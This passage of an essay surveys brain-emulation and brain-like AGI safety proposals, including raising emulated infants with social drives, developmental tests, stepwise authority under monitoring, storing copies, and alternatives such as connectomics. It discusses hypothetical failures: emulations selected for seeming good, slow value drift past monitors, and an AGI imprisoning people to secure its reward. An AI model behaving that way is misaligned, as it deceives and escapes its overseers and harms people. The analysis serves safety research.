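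Editing an infant emulation would be harder than choosing drives for a new design, because the engineers would have to find the right circuits in a copied brain that nobody fully understands. Byrnes reports in *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* that he has made good progress in understanding how these drives work but has a great deal left to do. An edit would also take the brain outside the human range, so although the result might be better than a brain with known human faults, the builders could no longer rely on the vast record of how human brains turn out.

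### Drives first, then a family

In 2017, David Jilk, Seth Herd and two colleagues proposed installing social drives in a brain-like AGI first and only then raising it among people. This order answers Yudkowsky's objection that a loving home only works if there is something in the child for it to act on. The group also argued that an AGI may need social drives to become intelligent. If so, even a company that cared nothing about safety would have a reason to include them.

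According to a summary of their paper, *Anthropomorphic reasoning about neuromorphic AGI safety*, posted on the website Hugging Face, the group also wanted rewards that wear off, as the pleasure of eating does when someone is full. Suppose that an AGI enjoys company, that the first hour each day is worth 1 unit of reward, and that every further hour is worth half as much as the one before. However much company it gets in a day, its total reward stays below

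1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ... = 2

An AGI that earned 1 unit of reward for every paperclip would always gain by making more, so a limit on reward removes one motive for taking over the world, but not all of them. If the AGI were 99% sure of having company tomorrow, it could still gain by raising that to 99.9%, and a powerful AGI might lock up its friends to do so.

Byrnes considers the 2017 paper generally reasonable and less naive than plans that rely on love alone. He agrees that the drives must come first, and says it is too early to plan the childhood until somebody understands them. He also doubts that the AGI would need as much teaching as Western parents might expect. He thinks it could learn mainly by watching, partly because the anthropologist David Lancy found that deliberate teaching is rare in most cultures, and that adults who do it are mostly trying to manage children's behaviour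 rather than pass on vital skills.

People tend to imitate those they admire, and parents can only hope that their son admires them rather than the violent boy in his class. Byrnes also suggests that programmers might be able to choose whom an AGI admires by adjusting how good or bad it feels about each person. Whoever controlled this setting would have enormous influence over the AGI's values, and using it on an emulated child would look a lot like brainwashing. Byrnes himself also distrusts honesty that comes from wanting a particular person's approval.

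The group's proposal still depends on accurate drives and a society that keeps the adult in check. Herd has since concluded that neither can be relied on. Jilk continued to defend a human-like upbringing in *Develop Anthropomorphic AGI to Save Humanity from Itself*, partly on the grounds that people have thousands of years of experience raising children and none with alien minds. He also sees an advantage in the many shifting motives such a mind would have, since the people he knows of who pursue a single goal without mercy remind him of sociopaths.

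### Lessons and tests

Goertzel and Pitt think moral teaching should match the AGI's stage of development. An AGI that hasn't learned to share with its peers will get little from a lecture on the nature of justice. Its teachers should let it watch them follow their own principles, and should explain why they reward or reproach it when they do so. If the AGI notices a teacher being inconsistent, it should ask why, because the answer may reveal a subtlety that the rule left out. For OpenCog, human players were to teach the AGI's characters inside a game.

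Such teaching has barely been tested. *A Multidimensional Approach to Raising Good Robots* reports a simulation in which what an agent learned from one kind of helpful behaviour carried over to another. This result is encouraging for robots, but that kind of transfer is much less than a moral education.

Researchers have done more work on measuring a developing mind's progress. *AGI Preschool* (Bugaj and Goertzel, 2009) describes virtual worlds, modelled loosely on preschools, for teaching early-stage systems and setting them tasks. *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012) draws on developmental psychology and proposes seven scenarios as milestones towards human-level AI. *Human Intelligence-Inspired Testing for the Developmental Stages of Artificial General Intelligence* (Peng, He and colleagues, 2026) matches its tests to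 children's ages and reports that large AI models still fall well short of children. These papers mainly test ability, while *The Tong Test* also aims to measure values, using five levels of tasks in a virtual world that can generate an endless number of them.

Suppose that a project uses one of these as a test of character. Suppose also that 5% of emulated children have a hidden moral flaw, that 95% of the sound children pass, and that 80% of the flawed ones pass too. The share of flawed children among those who pass is then

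(0.05 × 0.80) / (0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.95) ≈ 4.2%

Passing the test hardly changes the chance that a child is flawed. Failing is more informative, because about 17% of the children who fail are flawed. If the results were independent, ten such tests would bring the share of flawed children among those who passed them all below 1%, but a flaw that gets past one test will probably get past similar ones. These numbers are invented, but the problem has occurred in a real case. One of the Iowa patients with early frontal damage reached his first milestones on time and still grew up to steal and assault people.

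Milestones are also less informative about an emulation than about a child. A toddler who walks and talks on time is probably healthy in ways no doctor has checked, because different aspects of healthy development tend to go together in human children. The same can't be assumed of a brain model assembled from many separate measurements, which could be accurate in the regions that control walking and wrong in those that produce guilt.

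Repeated attempts make this problem worse. If a laboratory discards every child that fails the test and changes the model until one passes, it selects for whatever helps a child pass, which may include skill at seeming good. The test would be more trustworthy if the people adjusting the model never saw the results, but then they couldn't use the results to fix the model.

Jilk accepts that nobody can know what goals such an AGI would have as an adult, any more than parents can know this about their children. At best, he hopes it will want to preserve humanity as its creator and the source of its culture. He points to people who protect animals, an instinct he thinks is strongest in those who don't need animals to survive. But people have also wiped out many species without disliking them, so the comparison is only modestly reassuring.

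### Authority in steps

In an ordinary childhood, strength, intelligence and judgment grow at roughly the same pace, so adults can hand over responsibility a little at a time and see how the child uses it. Lee proposes continuing this gradual approach after an emulation has grown up. At first, the simulated humans would not modify themselves. They would work as ordinary researchers, for example on how to keep smarter versions of themselves safe. Then one volunteer would become slightly smarter while the others monitored her. She might describe her ideal world in detail and take a lie detector test, if a reliable one existed.

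This protects against a sudden, unexpected change in character. But the first step is bigger than it sounds, because Lee's ban on self-modification still allows a project to copy its best researchers many times and run them many times faster than a person. Either change would take them well outside the human range before the volunteer had altered any neurons.

Small steps can also add up. Suppose that each upgrade changes 1% of what the volunteer values, which is too little for her monitors to notice. After 100 upgrades she keeps

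0.99^100 ≈ 37%

of her original values. The monitors could catch this by comparing her with a stored copy of her original self instead of with last month's version. But they might not be able to tell whether she had changed for the worse or had understood something they couldn't. The lie detector wouldn't settle it either, because she could sincerely believe that her new values were better.

A commenter objected that an emulation can copy itself and rewrite its own mind until it no longer thinks like a human, whatever it was like at the start. Lee replied that simulated humans shouldn't modify themselves at first, and that although any superintelligence is dangerous, some kinds are less dangerous than others. Someone in the discussion also complained that people once planned to keep AIs in sealed boxes, but developers now connect them to the internet automatically because doing so is so valuable.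 A rule against self-modification could also be abandoned once it cost someone money.

Another worry is that the emulated researchers might not be sane. A commenter on Jilk's essay argued that safety falls quickly as errors accumulate in a copied mind. A team could copy a mind very well and still produce one that is severely insane and invents conspiracy theories millions of times faster than any human. Carers would notice that, but a slightly better copy might be sane enough to do useful AI research and still come up with an insane plan for making AI safe. Lee's first step would have emulated minds do this planning.

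To keep self-improvement under control, Goertzel and Pitt propose giving an AGI a strong built-in wish to consult people and other AGIs whenever it changes itself. This would slow its self-improvement but make it less likely to go wrong. They would also raise a community of AGIs with similar ethics, so that the others could correct any member that went wrong. They concede that the community would offer no protection if one member suddenly became far more capable than the rest.

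The community idea also works best if AGIs can inspect one another's minds, so Goertzel and Pitt favour designs that store much of their knowledge explicitly. Emulated brains would be poor members of such a community because one emulated person couldn't read another's synapses any better than a neuroscientist can. If they were all copies of one child, they would also share its blind spots.

It is also unclear where the steps should end. Jilk expects an AGI to need some control over human behaviour and institutions, beginning with nuclear weapons, and he accepts that humans would no longer be in charge. Slow steps would give people time to object before that point, but afterwards the AGI would decide whether to reverse any of them.

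### Storing copies and stopping

If deleting an emulation amounts to killing someone, a project with faulty or surplus copies needs an alternative to deletion. Lee suggests storing them, and notes that even the largest AI models fit on an ordinary computer's hard drive. An emulated brain would probably need more space. With 100 trillion synapses at ten bytes each, it would take up a petabyte, or about fifty 20-terabyte drives. That is still affordable for one child, and would cost much less than running the child for years.

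Storage preserves the child but doesn't repair it or undo anything it has already gone through. Somebody also has to keep the drives working and decide when the child should wake, perhaps long after everyone it knew has died. If the company goes bankrupt, its creditors may want to use the drives for something else. A thief who copied the files could run the child anywhere.

Storing copies makes it possible to end a project without killing anyone, which matters because a team with no humane way to stop has an excuse to carry on. Metzinger's moratorium would impose a halt from outside, but a team could also bind itself in advance, for instance by promising not to start a human brain if its simulated monkeys showed lasting distress. Lee doesn't name a result that should end the project, and a team will be badly placed to choose one if it waits until it has a troubled six-year-old and twenty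 years of work behind it.

### The price of going slowly

Almost all these precautions take time. Lee argues that simulated humans would be safer than other routes to superintelligence under the same competitive pressure. Lee also notes that AI companies are already willing to wait months before releasing a model. Months would not be enough to raise a child, because the live contact with carers alone could take more than a year, however fast the computers were.

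Byrnes also expects that in a world with many AGIs, competition would create pressure to replace joyful, generous ones with selfish, ruthless ones. A rival could take the ability to edit drives, developed for safety, and use it to quickly restore cruelty that a careful team might have spent years removing.

The Effective Altruism Forum post *a case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues that solving nearly all the problems of emulation would be wonderful, but that solving 5% to 95% of them would be quite bad. Partial progress would probably reveal enough about how brains work to speed up other kinds of AI, without producing a human mind that could help control them. If this is right, Lee's gradual progression from worms to humans would spend most of its time in that harmful range.

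Byrnes proposes a partial safeguard in a comment on Jilk's essay. He argues that research on human social drives does little to speed up AGI, so people who disagree about almost everything else could support it. He thinks research on the cortex's learning methods is mostly a bad idea for now, except in closed projects run by people who care about safety. On this view, a project should learn how the brain comes to care about others before it learns how the brain becomes so intelligent. But a faithful infant emulation needs both the social drives and the learning methods, and scanning a brain doesn't reveal the social drives first.

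Lee's plan depends on a long pause in work on superintelligence. Lee later clarified that the pause would apply only to general-purpose language models above some level of capability, not to medical AI. In 2012, Goertzel and Pitt doubted that any government could write such a rule, because nobody had a rigorous test for distinguishing useful, limited AI from dangerous AGI. They also expected countries that ignored a ban to gain an advantage, and thought violations would be hard to detect because software development, unlike nuclear testing, leaves no physical traces. One of their nine recommendations is to develop advanced AGI sooner rather than later, while the people leading the work still care about ethics.

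Jilk has a different reason to hurry. He cites an estimate by Martin Hellman that nuclear war has a 1% chance of happening each year, which adds up to about 54% by 2100, and he hopes that a friendly AGI would remove this danger. The same estimate can be used to price a delay. Ten extra years of careful rearing would carry a risk of

1 − 0.99^10 ≈ 9.6%

The delay would be worth it if it cut the chance of a dangerous AGI by more than about ten percentage points, assuming that a nuclear war and a dangerous AGI would be equally bad and that a friendly AGI would prevent the war. The delay could easily do that, because there are so many ways to get an infant mind wrong. But this counts only the risk of waiting, and assumes that no rival builds something worse in the meantime.

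| Safeguard | Failure it addresses | Remaining gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Small animals first, with embryos matched to data | Errors in the model of development | Animals may suffer, and data on later human stages are scarce |
| Choosing which drives to keep | Harmful parts of human nature | Side effects, and a brain with no human record |
| Social drives first, then a human upbringing | A child that love cannot reach | Nobody knows the drives well enough |
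| Developmental milestones | Faults that show in childhood | A child can pass and still become a dangerous adult |
| Authority in steps, with one monitored volunteer | Sudden changes in values | Slow drift, and monitors who fall behind |
| A community of similar AGIs | One member going wrong | Shared flaws, or one member far ahead of the rest |
| Storing copies and allowing a halt | Killing unwanted minds, or being unable to stop | Past suffering remains, and someone must provide care later |

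## What could be done instead of starting with an infant?

Each alternative to starting with an infant brain removes some of the risks of doing so, but most keep others or add new ones.

| Alternative | Risk it removes | Risk it keeps | Risk it adds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Emulating an adult | Getting a childhood wrong | Faulty learning rules, dangerous speed and copying | A volunteer's death during the scan |
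| Brain-like AGI that learns from video | Neglect by carers who are too slow | Missing or faulty social drives | Knowing about people without having known any |
| Brain-like AGI with specified goals | Dependence on copied human drives | Possible suffering | Goals that leave out something important |
| Mapping brains to study social drives | Running a human-like mind at all | Misuse of the findings | Possibly faster progress on dangerous AI |
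| Raising human intelligence biologically | Errors in a simulated brain, copying, high speed | A baby who can't consent, if the method edits embryos | Medical harm |
| Systems that are not moral patients | Harm to the system | Danger to others | False confidence that it can't suffer |

### Copying an adult

An adult volunteer has already had a childhood, so nobody has to design one. The builders can choose somebody whose friends and colleagues have known her for decades and can later judge whether the emulation seems like her. She can also consent to the scan, although it would probably kill her.

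An adult is harder to copy than an infant in one respect, because her memories and character depend on the strengths of trillions of synapses. A slightly blurred scan that would do little harm to a copy of an infant could erase much of what made the adult a good choice.

Both kinds of emulation need accurate rules for how neurons change with experience. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* (2026), an essay on the forum LessWrong, compares the effect of slightly wrong rules to that of long-term drug use. People who lose a lot of brain tissue can often still think and speak, but small chemical changes can alter memory and mood. An emulation with slightly wrong rules would be recognisable, but its personality and way of learning would have shifted. The essay calls it quite possible that the result would be "effectively drunk or insane".

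An adult emulation could do useful work for six months and then stop. An infant emulation would have to learn for about twenty years before it could do the same work, so an error in its learning rules would affect it for forty times as long. The error would also influence the child's character as it formed, whereas the adult's character would already be formed.

### Davidad's uploading plan

In 2023 the researcher known as davidad presented a plan that he thought might produce uploads (emulations of particular people) before 2040, given unlimited funding. He discussed it with Anders Sandberg and with Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in *Does davidad’s uploading moonshot work?* (2023). The plan is attractive because uploads of trusted researchers could work on AI safety faster than humans, and people might have better reasons to trust them than to trust a language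 model doing the same job.

Davidad argues from the speed of thought that a scan could ignore DNA and most of the cell's interior. People react quickly, so single neurons must respond even faster, and in that time a chemical can drift no farther than across a synapse. Everything else in a fast thought must be electrical, and in brain tissue voltages exist only across membranes. The scan would still have to identify dozens of kinds of protein in the membranes, because these determine how a neuron responds to signals. Davidad thought there was about a 70% chance that identifying them would be a serious obstacle.

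A commenter objected that most of what people care about takes longer than a three-second reaction. Five minutes of thought may depend on synaptic changes, which the argument from speed doesn't cover, and a childhood depends on them far more.

Davidad also estimated the cost. His method swells the tissue elevenfold in each direction before imaging it:

1,400 cm³ × 11³ ≈ 1.9 m³ of swollen tissue
1.9 m³ ÷ 10⁻¹⁴ m³ per second ≈ 1.9 × 10¹⁴ seconds of imaging
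1.9 × 10¹⁴ ÷ (3 × 10⁸ seconds in ten years) ≈ 600,000 microscopes

At $200,000 each, the light microscopes would cost about $120 billion. X-rays from a particle accelerator could cut the equipment cost to about $3 billion, but they can distinguish very few kinds of protein. More recently, the 2026 essay suggests that 16,000 light microscopes, with parts costing $1 billion to $2 billion in total, could scan a human brain in a year if engineers can combine today's fastest optics with the best methods of preparing tissue.

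Even with cheaper scans, researchers would need a way to check whether a model built from them is right. One participant in the dialogue feared that researchers would keep adjusting a flexible model until it fitted the data, and never learn what it lacked. In reply, Davidad suggested practising on organoids, small clumps of human neurons grown in a laboratory. Researchers would record a living organoid's activity, then slice and scan it, and check whether a model made from the scan reproduced the recording. This is a good test of the method, but it can't show whether a model would preserve behaviour or character, because an organoid has neither.

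Even a successful upload might be unable to learn. The dialogue's organiser recalled davidad comparing such an upload to H.M., a patient who could not form new memories. An adult in that state could still answer questions from what she already knew, but an infant's mind would not develop.

### Copying without understanding

Byrnes replied the next day with *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering* (2023). He would like the plan to work, because the safest kind of emulation would be one that nobody understands, a file that ran one clever, kind person and mostly broke if anybody altered it. Once people understand how the brain works, they can make much more dangerous changes. Byrnes imagines someone replacing all the innate drives with a drive to maximise a company's share price. He expects uploads to exist without other brain-like AGI for at most a couple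 of years.

Robin Hanson gives the main reason to think copying alone could work. The brain evolved to process signals reliably, so the parts of a cell that carry signals should be fairly isolated from everything else the cell does. Engineers have already built artificial ears and eyes by copying the signals and ignoring the rest.

In Byrnes's examples, the rest matters. When a mammal suckles her young, certain neurons fire together every few minutes and release oxytocin, which makes the milk flow. Explaining this took about twenty years, even though researchers knew exactly what they were trying to explain and could reach the cells unusually easily. Part of the answer was that these neurons release chemicals from their dendrites, the branches that usually receive signals.

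Another example is how animals learn to avoid a food that made them ill several hours after they ate it. A new taste starts chemical changes in certain neurons, and some of these changes last about eight hours. Anyone who assumed that a neuron's behaviour depends only on the last few seconds would struggle to explain the data.

Such gaps would be even harder to find in an infant emulation. The oxytocin researchers could adjust their model until it produced the right pulses, but there would be no adult original to compare an infant emulation with.

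Byrnes prefers to map a human brain, work out how it functions, go back for any measurements the first scan missed, and only then make uploads. This seems more likely to succeed than uploading a brain nobody understands, which probably wouldn't work. But it would also make uploads easier to misuse, because people would know how to alter them.

### A brain-like AGI without a human childhood

A brain-like AGI doesn't have to reproduce a particular person, so its builders have more freedom to choose how it learns. Byrnes suggests that it could learn most of what it needs about social life from videos, with some human contact. At a thousand times human speed, it could watch 20,000 hours of video in 20 hours, whereas 10,000 hours of live contact with one mind would take over a year. People could label which characters in the videos deserve admiration, and the AGI would then be more inclined to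 imitate them.

Recordings are a poor substitute for live company for human infants, but Byrnes points out that viewers can still be active, since they can guess what someone will do next and practise it afterwards. A brain-like AGI might also learn from recordings in ways that babies can't, since its designers would choose much of its learning machinery.

An AGI without the social drives could watch every film ever made and learn only to predict people, but one with them might want company. A childhood spent watching other people have company could then resemble the isolation of Harlow's monkeys. Builders who took this possibility seriously would have to restore some of the live contact that the videos were meant to replace.

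Byrnes's second path, which he calls "controlled AGI", relies less on human nature. The designers would choose a goal for the AGI, such as following instructions or designing a better solar cell without causing a catastrophe, and then use rewards and inspection of its internal workings to instill that goal. In one version, which he admits sounds stupid, the AGI would get a reward whenever it paid attention to a happy character in a video, in the hope that it would come to want people to be happy.

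On this path, people would judge an AGI by its goals, whereas on the first they would trust it because of the drives that produced its goals. Specifying the goals would avoid copying human spite or craving for status. But there is no example in nature of a mind whose goals somebody specified, while there are billions of people whose social drives usually make them tolerable to live with. Byrnes is somewhat more optimistic about the human-like path, but he wants researchers to work on both. An AGI with specified goals could also have some social drives, to protect against behaviour its designers had not foreseen.

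Even if specified goals worked at first, companies might loosen the AGI's controls bit by bit to make it faster or more capable.

### Mapping brains without running them

Building human-like social drives requires learning how they work, which might be possible without running a human-like mind. In *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective* (2023), Byrnes argues for studying them through connectomics, the mapping of connections between neurons. ("X-risk" means existential risk.) He thinks the cortex runs a fairly uniform learning algorithm, while the hypothalamus and brainstem, deep in the brain, contain hundreds of special-purpose circuits for the innate drives. A map of these deeper regions could show how the drives work, whereas a map of the cortex would mostly show what an animal had already learned.

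Byrnes thinks those regions contain a few thousand distinct groups of neurons, and that researchers carefully describe about ten more each year. At that rate, describing them all would take centuries.

Marblestone and Payne, in *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*, ask the US government for $150 million over five years to speed this up. They want complete wiring maps of five brains from animals with contrasting social lives:

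- a male and a female laboratory mouse
- a prairie vole, which forms lasting pairs
- a tree shrew, which is highly territorial
- a naked mole-rat, which lives in unusually cooperative colonies

Researchers could compare the maps to see which reward circuits all the animals share and which differ. If voles had a connection that mice lacked, that connection might help explain why voles bond. With only one or two animals mapped per species, some differences would be between individuals rather than species. Byrnes also warns that human social drives may differ in important ways even from those of chimpanzees, so researchers could learn general principles from the maps and still miss whatever a human-like child would need.

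The Effective Altruism Forum post *a case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* uses "partial brain emulation" for anything that reproduces some of what makes human brains powerful, which could be as small as an accurate long-term model of one neuron. One risk is that AI developers might take a model of a mouse's cortex, enlarge it many times over and train it on whatever they liked.

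According to the post, researchers would be tempted to fill gaps in their data with machine learning. Training a component that works is much easier than training one that works the way a human brain does, so each patch could make the system more capable but less human. The result might behave like a person for thirty seconds and then drift as its artificial learning rules took over. The post also expresses doubt that a project could keep its results secret for the many years it would need.

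This argument counts more against emulating an infant than an adult. An infant emulation is useless without the machinery for learning, which is what an AI developer would most want. An emulated adult who couldn't learn might still be useful, and would reveal less to AI developers.

Byrnes agrees that a project to emulate whole brains is probably harmful if nothing more is known about it, but he defends brain mapping. He thinks existing small studies have already measured most of what a whole-brain map could reveal about the learning algorithm. Someone can build a powerful AI without knowing what makes people compassionate, so researchers may never find out unless they deliberately look. The critic answers that AI safety researchers have often promised large safety gains in exchange for slightly faster AI progress, with bad results. He also doubts that work that avoids the core of intelligence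 can explain what a very intelligent mind will value.

The 2026 LessWrong essay implies that both sides may be overestimating the stakes. It estimates that spending $100 million on emulation would bring AGI forward by only about a day, because neuroscience has contributed little to AI and the work would be a small part of neuroscience. The figure is rough, and because it is an average, it could hide a small chance of a major discovery. Still, Byrnes has the better case for studying the deep regions alone. That case is weaker for a plan like Marblestone and Payne's, which would also publish the cortex.

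### Making people more capable

Researchers could try to make human minds better at solving the problem instead of building a new mind. *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (TsviBT, 2024) surveys ways to do this, with the goal of creating many people seven standard deviations above average in mental ability. Only about one person in a trillion would reach that level by chance, and a trillion is roughly nine times the number of people who have ever lived.

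TsviBT thinks the method that will work is to make a baby from a cell with many gene variants linked to high intelligence. Existing genetic scores explain a little over 12% of the variation in IQ, so a score correlates with IQ at about √0.12, or roughly one third. If scientists could raise the score by ten standard deviations, IQ should then rise by

10 × 1/3 ≈ 3.3 standard deviations, or about 50 points.

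That is only about half of the goal, and it assumes the relationship holds far beyond the range anyone has measured. Scientists also don't yet know how to set the chemical marks on such a cell's DNA to the state healthy development requires.

Such a child would still be an infant who hadn't agreed to the experiment, but it would grow up in a human body, at human speed and among people, and nobody could copy it ten thousand times. At 50 points above average it would be within the human range, so the record of how people turn out would be a fair guide to how it would develop. At seven standard deviations it would be outside that range in at least one respect, and there would be less reason to trust the record.

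Methods for adults avoid the problem of consent but would probably achieve less. TsviBT's optimistic limit for editing genes in adult brains is a gain of two or three standard deviations, because many relevant genes have their effect before adulthood. Linking distant parts of the brain with electrodes would probably take over a million connections to make a major difference. Current implants provide fewer than ten thousand, and they kill more neurons than they record.

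TsviBT considers emulation riskier than any of these methods, partly because the deep brain regions that matter most for human values are more varied than the cortex and so harder to model. A team that filled the gaps in its model with whatever worked could produce an intelligent mind with altered values. Byrnes doubts that having more intelligent people would by itself improve matters, because they would advance dangerous AI as well as research on making it safe.

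### Building systems that can't be harmed

All the options that involve a human-like artificial mind risk harming it. Bradley and Saad note that the most obvious way to avoid this risk is not to create AI systems that merit moral consideration, though they think this may be unrealistic and may not remain possible for long.

Avoiding this risk with an infant emulation means giving up the project. Designers of other systems could try leaving out one of Metzinger's four conditions for suffering. But nobody knows whether that would be enough to prevent suffering, and Byrnes expects brain-like AGI to be conscious whichever path its designers take, even if they try to prevent it. This approach is most plausible for narrow systems that have little in common with a brain.

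A system that feels nothing could still be dangerous. It might also be hard to convince people that it feels nothing, since Byrnes expects many to care about any AI with enough charm and a cute animated face.

### What could arrive in time?

Max Schons, the main author of the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, guesses that a first human emulation might be possible by the late 2040s at a cost of tens of billions of dollars, though it could take another 20 to 50 years. The LessWrong essay's author thinks even this would be a generic brain that couldn't learn, and expects AGI within twenty years and probably within five to ten. Extra money might not help much soon, because fewer than 500 people worldwide work on brain emulation, according to the report, and training more takes years.

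An AGI could speed up much of the work, but not all. Neurons grown for experiments need one to three months to mature, and researchers would have to test the method on mice before destroying a human brain. The essay estimates that an adult emulation would take at least six months after AGI arrived, and more realistically over a year.

An infant emulation would then need a childhood. The essay estimates that emulations could run at no more than about five times human speed on hardware like today's, because thousands of processors must exchange signals at every step. At that speed, twenty years of growing up would take at least four years. Running the emulation would cost about $40,000 an hour, so one childhood would cost about $1.4 billion at top speed and $7 billion at human speed.

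If AGI comes first, emulations could help control it only if governments halted further AI development while someone built them. Suppose that such a halt has a constant risk h of collapsing each month. The chance that it lasts T months is then

e^(−hT)

If the risk of the halt ending is 2% a month, the halt has a 79% chance of lasting the one year an adult emulation might need, but only a 30% chance of lasting the five years an infant would need, with one year for building and four for growing up. At 8% a month, the chances are about 38% for one year and less than 1% for five.

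According to the essay, a useful halt is unlikely, with a 10% chance that emulations would be useful in principle and, if so, a 10% chance that world politics would permit a halt. On those guesses, spending $100 million on emulation now would reduce the chance of an existential catastrophe by about three in a million.

Byrnes thinks AGI is somewhat more likely than not to arrive within twenty years, but he sees a real chance that it will take longer. If it does, gene-edited children could grow up before AGI arrives, and emulations might come before it too. *Digital people could make AI safer* adds that emulation research might be useful earlier by producing better links between brains and computers.

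Some of the other options don't require a long wait. Marblestone and Payne's five maps would take five years if the funding came through and the technology worked. In 2023 Byrnes hoped for a complete human map in the 2030s, but he has since suggested 2040 or later, which may be too late to guide the first brain-like AGI. Designers can already try to avoid making systems that suffer, starting with the ones they are building now.

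Some people might still want to start from an infant for reasons unrelated to controlling AI, such as wanting a child. They wouldn't have to finish before a rival did, so they could wait for better models of development and let the child grow up at human speed.
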